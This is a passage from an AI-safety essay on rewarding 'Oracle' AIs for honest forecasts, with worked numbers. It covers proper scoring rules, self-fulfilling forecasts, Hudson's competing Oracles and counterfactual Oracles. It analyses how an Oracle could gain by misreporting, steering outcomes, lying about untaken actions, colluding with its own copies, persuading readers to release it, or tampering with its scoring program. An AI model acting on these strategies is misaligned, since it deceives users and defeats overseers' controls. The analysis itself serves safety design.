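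*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes a result by Wu for forecasts of a continuous quantity. The rule that makes the forecaster gather the most precise information pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the true value and nothing otherwise. With an Oracle that already has precise information, this rule can give honest answers nearly the maximum reward, but it barely penalizes small misreports. Suppose the Oracle's errors follow a normal distribution and the designers accept anything within three standard deviations. An honest answer then earns the full reward 99.7% of the time and a wildly wrong one earns nothing, but an answer shifted by a whole standard deviation still earns the full reward 97.7% of the time.

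### Small misreports are cheap

The quadratic score has the same weakness. A report that differs from the Oracle's belief by d lowers the expected reward by d². An error of 0.1 loses 0.01, and an error of 0.01 loses 0.0001. This holds whatever the Oracle believes, so even on questions where honesty earns 0.99, a small deviation loses little reward.

Almost any outside incentive is enough to buy a small distortion. Suppose that users prefer confident answers, and that this adds b times the reported probability to the reward. The Oracle now maximises

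−(o − p)² + bo

and its best report is p + b/2, unless that exceeds 1. With b = 0.02, it overstates every probability by one percentage point. The bonus has no threshold below which it is harmless, because the gain from a sufficiently small distortion always exceeds the cost. One percentage point may not matter to anyone. A bonus of 0.2 would shift reports by ten points, though, and each would still cost only 0.01 in accuracy.

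Another bounded rule could penalize small misreports heavily at some probabilities, but not at all of them. The slope of G at any report is the reward if the event happens minus the reward if it does not. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the slope can rise only from −1 to 1 over the whole curve. Small misreports lose more expected reward where the slope changes quickly, and the quadratic score spreads the rise evenly. A designer who wants larger penalties for errors around 90% must accept smaller ones elsewhere. The V-shaped rule puts the entire rise at the tip, so a misreport that stays on the same side of the tip as the true belief loses nothing.

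The logarithmic score avoids this limit because its rewards are unbounded. An Oracle that is 99% sure and reports 98% loses about 0.003 in expected reward, some thirty times the quadratic penalty. At 50%, an error of one percentage point lowers the expected reward by only about 0.0002. The logarithmic score therefore suits designers who care most about errors near certainty, where an Oracle's beliefs will usually lie if its questions are nearly settled.

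### Hedging by a risk-averse Oracle

An Oracle may also misreport to avoid risk. Liu and Saona give an example with a quadratic reward that runs from 0 to 100. A forecaster who is 75% sure of success and reports it honestly receives 93.75 for a success and 43.75 for a failure, an average of 81.25. Reporting 50% guarantees 75, so a sufficiently risk-averse forecaster reports 50% instead.

A less risk-averse agent distorts its reports less. An agent with the exponential utility of Forethought's main example, paid in dollars on this scale, would report about 68% instead of 75%. Risk aversion makes a gamble on manipulation less attractive, as the previous section showed, but it also pushes the Oracle's ordinary forecasts too close to 50%.

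Designers who know the Oracle's attitude to risk can adjust the payments to cancel its effect, and Liu and Saona show how to do this for exponential utility. Without that knowledge, designers have few rules to choose from. In the binary case, if a rule is proper for every degree of risk aversion, the report either has no effect on the payment or affects it only through which outcome the Oracle called more likely, with some exceptions for reports of complete certainty.

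Random prizes, which Liu and Saona mention in their survey of earlier work, avoid this problem. A designer can use the quadratic score as the probability of winning a fixed prize. An Oracle that is 90% sure then has a 91% chance of the prize if it is honest and a smaller chance otherwise, so it reports honestly as long as it prefers the prize to nothing. Honesty and deviation now lead to the same two possible rewards, so the break-even probability no longer depends on the Oracle's attitude to risk either.

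### Paying for a batch of forecasts

Asking many questions at once could also bring the honest reward close to the maximum, because luck averages out. A commenter proposed this in a 2022 forum discussion about training AIs on human feedback. The evaluator would penalise any set of answers with a simple property that it considered extremely unlikely, such as failing a calibration test. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability happen. Honest answers would rarely incur the penalty, even if every outcome were uncertain.

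The commenter imagined an evaluator who does not know the answers but has accurate probabilities for them, and conceded that real evaluators lack such probabilities. Testing forecasts against actual outcomes avoids this problem, at least for questions whose answers eventually become known.

Suppose an Oracle gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance. The number that happen averages 70, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, and is within 14 of that average about 99.8% of the time. If the designers give a reward of 1 when the number is from 56 to 84 and 0 otherwise, an honest Oracle earns 0.998 on average, compared with 0.79 under the quadratic score for the same events.

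Dishonest and ignorant forecasters also pass. Suppose half of the events have a 95% chance of happening and the other half have a 45% chance. An Oracle that reports the average, 70%, for all of them passes more than 99.9% of the time but tells its users nothing about which events are likely. Gneiting and Raftery observe that forecasts based on historical averages are likewise calibrated by construction but often vague. An Oracle that lies by reporting 70% for ten events it knows will not happen, and is honest about the other ninety, still passes roughly 95% of the time.

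The events must also be independent. If all 100 depend on whether there is a recession, so that either all happen or none do, an honest Oracle fails every time.

More refined tests have often made matters worse. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with how often its events happened. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) describe events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster almost never states the same probability twice, so each forecast forms its own group and differs from the outcome by at least a third. If a forecaster always says 50%, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of events grows. They prove that on all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never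 increases the error and often reduces it.

Their own measure removes the incentive to lie. It works as follows:

1. Pick a dividing line at random between 0 and 1, and sort the forecasts into those below it and those above.
2. In each group, subtract the number of events that happened from the sum of the forecasts, and square the result.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T², where T is the number of forecasts.
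4. Average over all possible dividing lines.

When an Oracle gives honest forecasts for T independent events, its expected error is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the events, divided by T², and no other set of forecasts has a lower expected error. With 100 events at 70%, that is 21/10,000, or 0.0021. If the designers pay 1 minus the error, an honest Oracle earns 0.9979 on average.

The reward for knowledge shrinks in proportion. If the 100 events come at random from a large pool, half with a 95% chance and half with 45%, a forecaster who always says 70% has an expected error of 0.0021. One who can tell the two kinds apart has an expected error of about 0.0015. Under the quadratic score, the same knowledge improves the expected score by 0.0625 per question, a hundred times the difference between those errors. A single large lie also carries almost no penalty. Misstating the probability of one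 event by 0.5 adds 0.25/10,000, or 0.000025, to the expected error.

The Oracle should give all its forecasts before it learns any outcomes. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) reports that a forecaster who predicts events in sequence can lower its calibration error by basing its forecasts on past outcomes. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) describes incentives to offset earlier errors by deliberately getting later events wrong and to exaggerate uncertainty. Even without feedback, rewarding the Oracle for a batch of a hundred answers gives it an interest in all of them at once, which weakens the safeguard of limiting its reward to a single question.

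### Asking questions with nearly settled answers

Better questions can combine a small gap with a large reward for knowledge, because the Oracle can be nearly certain of an answer that users don't know. Suppose that people without special knowledge would put an event at 50%, and the Oracle can work out that it is 99% likely. Under the quadratic score, doing that work raises the Oracle's expected reward from 0.75 to 0.99. This 0.24 increase is most of the 0.25 between the uninformed reward and the maximum, so the Oracle could gain only the remaining 0.01 by interfering with the event.

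The table compares the options. In each case, an Oracle that did no work would report 50%, and doing the work gives it evidence for either "yes" or "no", equally strong whichever way it points. The batch figures refer to the reward for all 100 questions together.

| Rule, and how sure the Oracle becomes | Honest reward | Reward for doing the work | Cost of one 10-point misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
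| Quadratic, 70% | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Flattened quadratic (0.96 + 0.04 × score), 70% | 0.992 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| Hartline and colleagues' measure, 100 questions, 70% | 0.998 | 0.0004 | 0.000001 |
| Quadratic, 99% | 0.990 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Only the last row has both a high honest reward and a substantial reward for knowledge. A gross lie also carries a large penalty there, since an Oracle that is 99% sure of "yes" but reports 1% expects to lose about 0.96. The penalty for small misreports is no larger than before.

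The drawback is that this limits which questions qualify. To keep the quadratic gap below 0.01, the Oracle must be about 99% sure of its answer, and for 0.001 it must be about 99.9% sure. It might be that sure about whether a long proof contains an error or whether a document mentions a certain payment, but it will not be that sure about next year's share prices, however capable it becomes.

Designers also need to tell which questions are nearly settled. They can sort questions into kinds in advance and look at scores on past questions of each kind. This is better than relying on the Oracle's report on the question itself. If designers rewarded only forecasts above 99%, an Oracle that was 80% sure would have to claim more than 99% to get any reward. If the past forecasts were honest and did not influence the outcomes, one minus their average quadratic score estimates the average gap. But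 a kind with a low average gap can still include a few hard questions. An average of 0.01 might come from 96 questions with no gap and four with the full 0.25, where the temptation is strongest.

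## Choosing a reward when the answer can change the outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast does not affect the event, but many useful forecasts do. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives the example of a highly trusted Oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy does not determine which one the Oracle should give.

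### Forecasts that make themselves true

Let f(o) be the probability of an event after the Oracle announces the forecast o. The forecast is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if f(o) = o. Oesterheld and colleagues use this as their standard of honesty, because an Oracle that announces a self-fulfilling forecast still believes it afterwards.

If small changes in the forecast have only small effects, at least one self-fulfilling forecast exists. There is exactly one if changing the forecast always moves the true probability by less than some fixed fraction, below one, of that change. If people's behaviour changes suddenly when the forecast crosses some threshold, there may be none. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%, and distancing prevents the cases. A forecast above 50% then leads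 to few cases and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

There can also be several self-fulfilling forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. With the formula they made up for how readers react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling.

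Under the quadratic score, the Oracle's expected reward is now

1 − f(o)[1 − f(o)] − [o − f(o)]²

An Oracle with influence can raise this reward by making the event more predictable. In the bank example, forecasts of 10% and 90% both earn 0.91, but the best report is 100%, which raises the true probability of a run to 94.6% and earns 0.946 on average. No report below 60% earns more than about 0.922. An Oracle with no interest in banks would therefore announce that a run is certain, even though it could have truthfully announced a 10% risk.

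### A worked example with little influence

Suppose an event is 70% likely if the Oracle says 70%, and the true probability moves by 0.2 of any change in the report. This fraction is the Oracle's influence. The only self-fulfilling forecast is 70%, and it earns 0.790. If the Oracle adds x to its report, the true probability rises by 0.2x, so the report is too high by 0.8x. Its expected reward becomes

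0.79 + 0.08x − 0.6x²

The expected reward is highest when x = 0.08/1.2, or about 0.067. The Oracle then reports 0.767, the true probability becomes 0.713, and the expected reward rises from 0.790 to 0.793. An honest answer earns 99.7% of the best possible expected reward, but the Oracle can still earn slightly more by misreporting.

Doubt about whether the forecast will have any effect does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. The expected reward is the same if an influence of 0.2 means a 20% chance that the true probability moves all the way to the reported figure and an 80% chance that it doesn't move at all. Exaggerating is therefore worthwhile here even with only a 20% chance of working. As with the bonus for confident answers in the previous section, a small enough exaggeration always gains more reward than it loses.

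With more influence, the distortion grows quickly. Honesty earns 0.790 in every row of this table.

| Influence | Best report | True probability after the report | Error | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.703 | 0.023 | 0.791 |
| 0.2 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 0.053 | 0.793 |
| 0.3 | 0.850 | 0.745 | 0.105 | 0.799 |
| 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.820 |

Asking nearly settled questions limits the error. If the starting probability is 99% and the influence is 0.2, the Oracle reports 100% and the true probability becomes 99.2%. The report is still dishonest, but it is wrong by less than one percentage point.

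### Why the honest report is almost never the best one

The same thing happens under other proper scoring rules. Let G be the convex curve behind a rule, G′ its slope and G″ the rate at which the slope changes. If the Oracle raises its report slightly, its expected reward changes at the rate

G″(o)[f(o) − o] + f′(o)G′(o)

where f′(o) is its influence at that report. The part with G″ pulls the report towards the truth, and the part with f′ is the reward for steering the outcome. At a self-fulfilling forecast the pull towards the truth is zero, so honesty can be optimal only if the reward for steering is also zero. That requires the influence to vanish at exactly that forecast, or the curve to be flat there. The quadratic curve is flat only at 50%.

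Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that any self-fulfilling forecast is also the best report is zero. The theorem covers only forecasts strictly between 0 and 1, so an Oracle may still do best by honestly reporting a probability of 0 or 1. The result also holds for any number of possible outcomes.

The formula also shows how large the error is. For a yes-or-no question where the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the rate to zero gives

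o − f(o) = f′(o) × G′(o)/G″(o)

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, in general, the corresponding expression is an upper limit on the error. The influence, f′, is how much the truth changes with the report. The slope, G′, is how much the Oracle gains by making the event more likely, and G″ is how heavily the rule penalises small misreports. In the example, the influence is 0.2, the slope at 0.767 is 0.533, and G″ is 2, which gives an error of 0.053.

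The report is further from the self-fulfilling forecast than from the truth, because the truth has moved towards the report. To limit this larger distance, Oesterheld and colleagues divide their limit on the distance from the truth by one minus the influence, provided the influence is below 1. Here that gives 0.053/0.8, or the 0.067 found above.

### Scoring rules that shrink the error

A designer may have little control over the answer's influence on the outcome but can choose the reward curve. The logarithmic score does better than the quadratic score here. In the 70% example, its best report is about 0.752, with an error of 0.041 instead of 0.053. For an influence of 0.2, its largest error at any probability is about 0.045, compared with 0.10 for the quadratic score. It also never rewards a claim of certainty unless the event becomes certain.

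For yes-or-no questions, the designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a curve whose slope is small compared with the slope's rate of change. If the slope is e^(Ko), its rate of change is K times as large, so the error is at most the influence divided by K. With an influence of 0.2 and K = 20, the error cannot exceed one percentage point. In the example, the Oracle would report 0.7125 and the true probability would be 0.7025.

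Under that rule, however, the penalty for a misreport of a given size is about nine million times as large when the true probability is 90% as when it is 10%. If all rewards have to fit between 0 and 1, the penalty at 10% almost disappears. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that an AI trained this way might learn to forecast well only where the penalties are large. A symmetric version, with a slope proportional to e^(K(o − 0.5)) − e^(−K(o − 0.5)), has the same one-point limit and treats "yes" and "no" alike. It is less lopsided, but the penalty for a small misreport is still about 1,500 times as large at 90% as at 50%.

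Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any rule with such a guarantee, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, and also as the Oracle's influence grows. This is true even if the designer considers only probabilities between, say, 25% and 75%. The designer also has to choose a rule that fits the greatest influence the Oracle might have, which the designer may not know.

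With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every pattern of influence of a given strength. Forecasts for a yes-or-no question lie on a line, but forecasts for three outcomes fill a triangle, and G is a surface above that triangle, with contour lines. The proof constructs a case in which moving the report along a contour shifts the true probabilities uphill, towards more predictable outcomes. The misreport loses little reward because the surface has the same height all along the contour, and the gain from more predictable outcomes is larger than that loss.

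For small influences, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence. The constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so for an influence of 0.2 the theorem rules out guaranteeing an error below about 0.0025. Rules much better than the quadratic score could therefore exist, but the theorem does not show that they do.

### How large the errors were in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also measured the errors in a simple simulation with five possible outcomes and the quadratic score. They generated 1,000 random patterns of influence, in which the true probabilities were a linear function of the reported ones, and calculated the best report for each. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948.

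The average error was 0.100, and the average distance from the self-fulfilling forecast was 0.152. Both are distances between whole lists of probabilities. Moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of about 0.10. The errors varied a good deal, with half below 0.076 and a quarter above 0.138.

These figures are weak evidence of how dishonest a real Oracle would be. The average influence in the simulation was about 0.56, nearly three times that in the 70% example, and few real forecasts have so much effect. Influence alone was a poor guide to the error in the simulation, with a correlation of only 0.31. The error was more closely correlated (0.41) with how far the self-fulfilling forecast was from giving all five outcomes equal probability.

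### Training that holds the outcomes fixed

Instead of changing the scoring rule, designers can change how the Oracle learns from it. The idea is to improve the forecast as if the outcome would have been the same whatever the Oracle had said:

1. The Oracle announces a forecast.
2. People react, and the event happens or doesn't.
3. The training program works out which small change to the forecast would have scored better on that outcome.
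4. It adjusts the Oracle in that direction, and the process starts again with a new forecast.

The average adjustment follows G″(o)[f(o) − o], which pulls the forecast towards the truth, and leaves out the reward for steering the outcome. It is zero at a self-fulfilling forecast, so training can settle there. Programmers call this method a stop-gradient because it stops the training signal from passing through the forecast's effect on the world.

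In the 70% example, suppose the Oracle starts at 0.767 and each new forecast equals the true probability that resulted from the previous one. The forecasts are then 0.767, 0.713, 0.703, 0.701 and so on, approaching 0.7. This simple procedure always converges if the influence stays below some fixed number less than 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that smaller adjustments also converge, under the quadratic score, if the Oracle starts close enough to a self-fulfilling forecast where the influence is below 1. When no self-fulfilling forecast exists, as in the Covid-19 example, training has no forecast to converge to.

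The method works only if every part of training ignores the forecast's effects. Reinforcement learning that tries various answers and reinforces the ones that score well takes those effects into account, so it would lead the Oracle back to 0.767. Choosing among several training methods by the total score that each one's Oracle achieves would do the same. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that even with the right training signal, the trained model may pursue some other objective on new questions.

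Training only on past events does not guarantee that an Oracle will ignore its own influence either. The Oracle's forecasts never affected the events in historical data, so an Oracle that ignores its influence and one that exploits it could perform equally well in training. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls the first kind "consequence-blind" and considers it ideal for safety, but its authors say they do not know how to make training more likely to produce it.

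A forum post on the method, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, adds that such an Oracle may still influence outcomes while finding a self-fulfilling forecast. For example, suppose a man often asks an Oracle what he will do next and tends to follow its forecasts. Forecasts that work well as suggestions come true more often, so training strengthens them, and his behaviour becomes more regular even though nobody rewarded the Oracle for making him predictable.

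### Forecasting what would happen under each action

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be right, because a forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20% and any other leaves it at 90%. The highest-scoring report is exactly 70%, which earns 0.87 under the quadratic score, whereas any report above 70% earns less than 0.59. Given a report of 70%, the hospital withholds the extra care and the patient has a 90% risk of dying.

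The hospital could instead ask for two conditional forecasts, one for each course of action. The honest answers, 90% and 20%, stay correct whatever the hospital does with them. Boeken and colleagues work out when conditional forecasts remove the problem of forecasts that make themselves false. The condition has to account for every way the forecast could affect the outcome. In the Covid-19 example, conditioning on whether the government imposes distancing is enough if the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision, but not if people also stay at home because they have read the forecast.

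Correct conditional forecasts don't always earn the most. If the Oracle honestly reports a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it, the hospital provides the care and the Oracle's expected reward is 0.84. If it instead says that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds the care, the 90% forecast is accurate, and the expected reward is 0.91. The false forecast doesn't reduce the Oracle's reward, because the hospital never finds out what would have happened with extra care.

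This difficulty is general. Boeken and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an ordinary scoring rule cannot guarantee correct forecasts, even for the action people actually take, unless the designer knows something about how forecasts lead to actions.

One remedy is to reward the Oracle mainly for how well things turn out. If the hospital gives it 1 when the patient survives and 0 otherwise, plus half the quadratic score, honesty earns 0.8 + 0.42 = 1.22 and the lie earns 0.1 + 0.455 = 0.555. The small accuracy reward encourages an honest forecast for the chosen action. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast and the accuracy reward is too small to outweigh the difference in value between any two actions. However, the hospital has to put a value on every outcome, and the Oracle now has a direct interest in what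 happens, both of which building an Oracle was partly meant to avoid.

The hospital could also choose its action at random, giving every action some chance, and divide the Oracle's score by the probability of the action it took. The Oracle's expected reward is then the sum of its scores for all the actions, so it gains nothing by making one action more likely than another. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action even occasionally, and withholding useful care at random is a clear example of such an action.

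### Making Oracles compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more Oracles and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If one of them steers the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, every Oracle's score rises by the same amount, so no Oracle's reward changes. An Oracle can increase its reward only by being more accurate than the others.

The rule for choosing an action also matters. In one version, the decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the one that looks best. Suppose both Oracles claim that extra care raises the risk to 95%. Each earns 0.91 − 0.91 = 0. If one of them switches to the honest 20%, the hospital provides the care. The honest Oracle's expected score is then 0.84 and its rival's is 0.28, so the honest one gains 0.56 and the other loses the same amount.

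Hudson proves that it is an equilibrium for all the Oracles to forecast honestly, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own answer. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action that is actually best by her own preferences, and the forecasts for that action are honest. A lie about an action she doesn't take may go unpunished, but if the lie is large enough, a rival can gain by exposing it. Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must be zero-sum in this way. He infers that the incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

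Competition also removes the incentive to exaggerate in the 70% example. Suppose the true probability depends on the average of two Oracles' forecasts. If one reports 70% and the other reports 70% plus x, the average rises by x/2 and the true probability by 0.1x. The exaggerating Oracle's forecast is then off by 0.9x and its rival's by 0.1x, so exaggerating lowers its expected reward by 0.81x² − 0.01x², or 0.8x². The gain proportional to x cancels because both Oracles receive it.

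Hudson's theorems assume that all the Oracles know the true probabilities. Without this assumption, steering can again increase an Oracle's reward. If one Oracle knows that the wording of its answer will raise the probability of an event from 70% to 90%, and its rival does not, the first can report 90% and get an expected score of 0.91. The rival reports 70% and gets an expected score of 0.87, so the first Oracle gains 0.04 by steering. The theorems also assume that the Oracles care only about their own rewards. Two copies of one model that both wanted a particular outcome could agree to lie, and neither would lose any reward as long as both kept to the agreement.

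The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for a forecast for each restaurant without saying what he would order, so an Oracle could still influence his choice of dish. A detailed list may be very long, but the diner can repeatedly divide it in half and ask which half contains the better option, so a thousand actions take about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. The decision-maker had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts. The training signal deliberately included the effect of each forecast on that choice. Networks trained without competition became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, but their accuracy across all actions improved early on and then fell sharply. The decision-maker's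 results levelled off at the same point. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving.

In a second experiment, Hudson took networks that had already learned to steer the decision-maker and tried to train them to stop. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. This is useful evidence that the method can correct steering, but only in networks that were deliberately trained to steer. A large language model might influence people in ways that an eight-action environment cannot represent.

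A large group of forecasters can reduce the problem without zero-sum rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a market whose forecast is the weighted average of its traders' forecasts, with each trader paid by an ordinary proper scoring rule. A trader with a tenth of the weight has a tenth of the influence. In the 70% example, ten equal traders would each report about 70.5%, and the error would fall from 5.3 percentage points to 0.4. This assumes that the traders choose independently, and copies of the same AI might not.

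### Removing predictability from the score

If designers could observe the event's true probability, they could pay 1 − [o − f(o)]², which doesn't depend on how predictable the event is. Every accurate forecast would then earn the maximum, even a forecast of 50%, so the Oracle would earn nothing extra by steering the outcome. Designers can't observe the probability directly, but Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate the squared error without bias when the same forecast applies to several independent events.

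With two events, the estimate works as follows:

- If both happen, the estimated squared error is (1 − o)².
- If neither happens, it is o².
- If exactly one happens, it is (0.5 − o)² − 0.25.

Suppose the Oracle correctly says that each of two similar patients has a 70% chance of recovering. Both recover 49% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0.09. Neither recovers 9% of the time, which gives 0.49, and exactly one recovers 42% of the time, which gives −0.21. Weighted by these probabilities, the estimates average zero. If the designers pay 1 minus the estimate, the honest Oracle earns 1 on average. An Oracle that makes both patients certain to recover, and says so, also earns 1.

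This payment keeps the full penalty for ignorance, unlike the flattened rules in the previous section. An Oracle that reports 50% for a group of patients with a 99% chance of recovery loses 0.24 on average, just as it would under the quadratic score. The method gives honest answers nearly the maximum reward on uncertain questions, provided the same situation occurs at least twice. That suits a hospital with many similar patients better than someone asking about a single election.

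The events must also be independent. An Oracle that could arrange for exactly one of the two patients to recover would report 50% and receive an estimated error of −0.25, for a reward of 1.25. Designers would have to be sure that the Oracle can't influence the two cases separately. Even then, steering the outcome would neither raise nor lower the reward, so any interest in the outcome apart from the reward could be enough to make an Oracle steer.

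### Choosing among several honest forecasts

An Oracle that always gives self-fulfilling forecasts may still have several to choose from. In the bank example, 10%, 60% and 90% would all be honest, but their consequences for the bank would be very different. The Oracle can't choose between them by accuracy, because all three are accurate.

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an Oracle that compares the rewards for honest forecasts never prefers one that lies between two others, because the curve G bends upwards. Given honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, it would therefore reject 60%. The quadratic score gives 10% and 90% the same reward, but a rule that gave a slightly higher reward when the event happened would favour 90%. The simple form of the exponential rule for yes-or-no questions also favours higher forecasts, because its slope is always positive. If "yes" means a bank run, the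 Oracle has a reason to pick the self-fulfilling forecast with the highest risk of one.

If training treats outcomes as fixed, the Oracle's starting forecast determines which forecast it settles on. Suppose each new forecast equals the probability that resulted from the previous one. In the bank example, an Oracle that starts below 60% then moves towards 10%, and one that starts above 60% moves towards 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this is probably safer than letting the Oracle choose the forecast that earns the most, but the bank's survival would still depend on how someone happened to initialise the model.

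They suggest using such an Oracle only where there is a single self-fulfilling forecast and its consequences are acceptable. An influence well below 1 everywhere guarantees only one such forecast, but designers would have to measure that influence for the kind of question they want to ask. When the forecast acts through a decision that people control, such as whether to provide extra care, conditional forecasts can leave the choice to them. Conditional forecasts are less useful for the bank, where the forecast acts through thousands of separate depositors. A forecast conditional on what all of them do would leave almost nothing to predict.

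## Rewarding only unread answers, and guarding against rewards from elsewhere

Scoring rules and competition are meant to keep the Oracle from gaining reward by influencing its readers, but they don't restrict that influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that do. The counterfactual Oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads, and the low-bandwidth Oracle chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. Both designs limit what an Oracle can gain through its readers, but another agent, such as a later AI or a second Oracle, might still find a way to reward it.

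### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A counterfactual Oracle works as follows:

1. People ask about a measurable quantity F, and the Oracle gives an answer o.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Erasure has a small probability ε, such as 1%.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts the Oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then do people see the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. A program stores it, waits for the true value of F from a source that the designers chose in advance, and pays the Oracle by a proper scoring rule.

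The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. On average the Oracle earns ε times its expected score after an erasure, and because ε is the same for every answer, it doesn't affect which answer is best. Nobody reads an erased answer, so the probabilities for F are the same whatever the Oracle said. This is the condition that proper scoring rules require, so the Oracle does best by reporting the value it expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

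Under this rule, the Oracle earns nothing by influencing readers. In the escape model from the first section, a message that persuades people to release the Oracle works only if they read it, and by then the Oracle's episode has ended with a reward of 0. If the message is erased unread, it counts as a wrong answer. The Oracle that forecast a patient's death and then killed him would also gain nothing, because it would have to escape first.

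Outcome uncertainty still leaves a reward gap, which the Oracle could close if something fixed the outcome without help from readers.

### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was erased, the companies' profits were fixed at 25, 24, and so on down to 0. If people saw the forecast, each company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the profit the Oracle had predicted for it.

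The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people read. A company that would have earned 6 if nobody had read its forecast earns 7.8 once people read a forecast of 6. By the same formula, when people read a perfectly trained Oracle's forecasts, every company's profit is 1.3 times its forecast, which gives a typical error of about 4.4 on forecasts that range from 0 to 25.

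A user who knows the size of the effect can correct for it privately. But if she publishes the corrected figure of 7.8, the profit becomes 8.88. The only self-fulfilling forecast for this company is 10.5, and a counterfactual Oracle is not rewarded for finding it.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes this the main objection to counterfactual questions. Anyone reading the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, so if readers' beliefs affect the outcome, the answer describes the wrong world. Heitzig proposes that the Oracle report a range instead. Under a mild assumption about how readers react, the range runs from the value that would result if the Oracle declined to answer to the self-fulfilling value reached by repeated correction. For the company above, that would be 6 to 10.5. A rule fixed in advance determines the range,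 so the Oracle can't choose among several self-fulfilling answers. However, the range can be too wide to be useful, and Heitzig acknowledges that proper scoring rules are hard to apply to sets of values.

The objection holds for forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict, but not when people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer.

### Questions that suit a counterfactual Oracle

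*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for this design asked what people would have achieved if they had done difficult work themselves. One entrant in *Contest* would ask the Oracle to predict the best posts on a research forum over some future period. If the answer is erased, the researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how closely the prediction matches them. If it isn't erased, the researchers get something close to their future work early. Another entrant would commit to writing, a week later, the most useful message he could to his past self, and would ask the Oracle to predict that message.

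These questions require people to do the work whenever an answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will be effective is informative only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. At an erasure rate of 1%, people would do the work for about one question in a hundred.

The scoring program also has to be able to finish scoring the answer. An entrant in *Contest* noticed that an Oracle that predicts next year's newspapers would not warn of a disaster severe enough to destroy the scoring program, because the Oracle could never earn a reward for that forecast. Users might take its silence as a sign that no disaster is coming.

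### Learning from rare erasures

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. An erasure means that the system has picked the question for training. The system picks after the Oracle has answered, so the Oracle cannot give careful answers to the questions used for training and careless or manipulative ones to the rest.

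Rare erasure makes learning slow. If 1% of answers are erased, an Oracle needs about 10,000 questions to learn from 100 of them. A participant in *Problems with counterfactual oracles* added that a learning program might treat the zero rewards for read answers as evidence that those answers were bad. Skipping the learning step for read answers is safer. He also worried that an untrained Oracle might give a harmful answer by chance, and another participant suggested training it on past data before anyone used it.

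A harder problem is protecting the scoring program. Wei Dai recommends storing the answer with as little processing as possible and measuring its distance from a true value that somebody obtains independently. If a complicated program judges similarity, as in the forum example, the Oracle might find text that the program wrongly rates as similar. Even a simple program runs on a physical machine, and a commenter objected that a capable Oracle could still look for ways to tamper with it. Wei Dai came to agree that the danger remains, since an Oracle trying to match the recorded value could try to change the record. Erasure prevents readers from affecting the reward, but the method still assumes that the machinery is secure.

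### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth Oracle may give only answers from a list L, which contains nothing that could lead to the Oracle's release. In the extreme case, it can say only "yes" or "no". To allow longer answers, designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only answers shorter than that.

People always read these answers, and the Oracle earns its reward from what happens next. To ask which of several shares will do best over a week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

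(|L| − r)/(|L| − 1)

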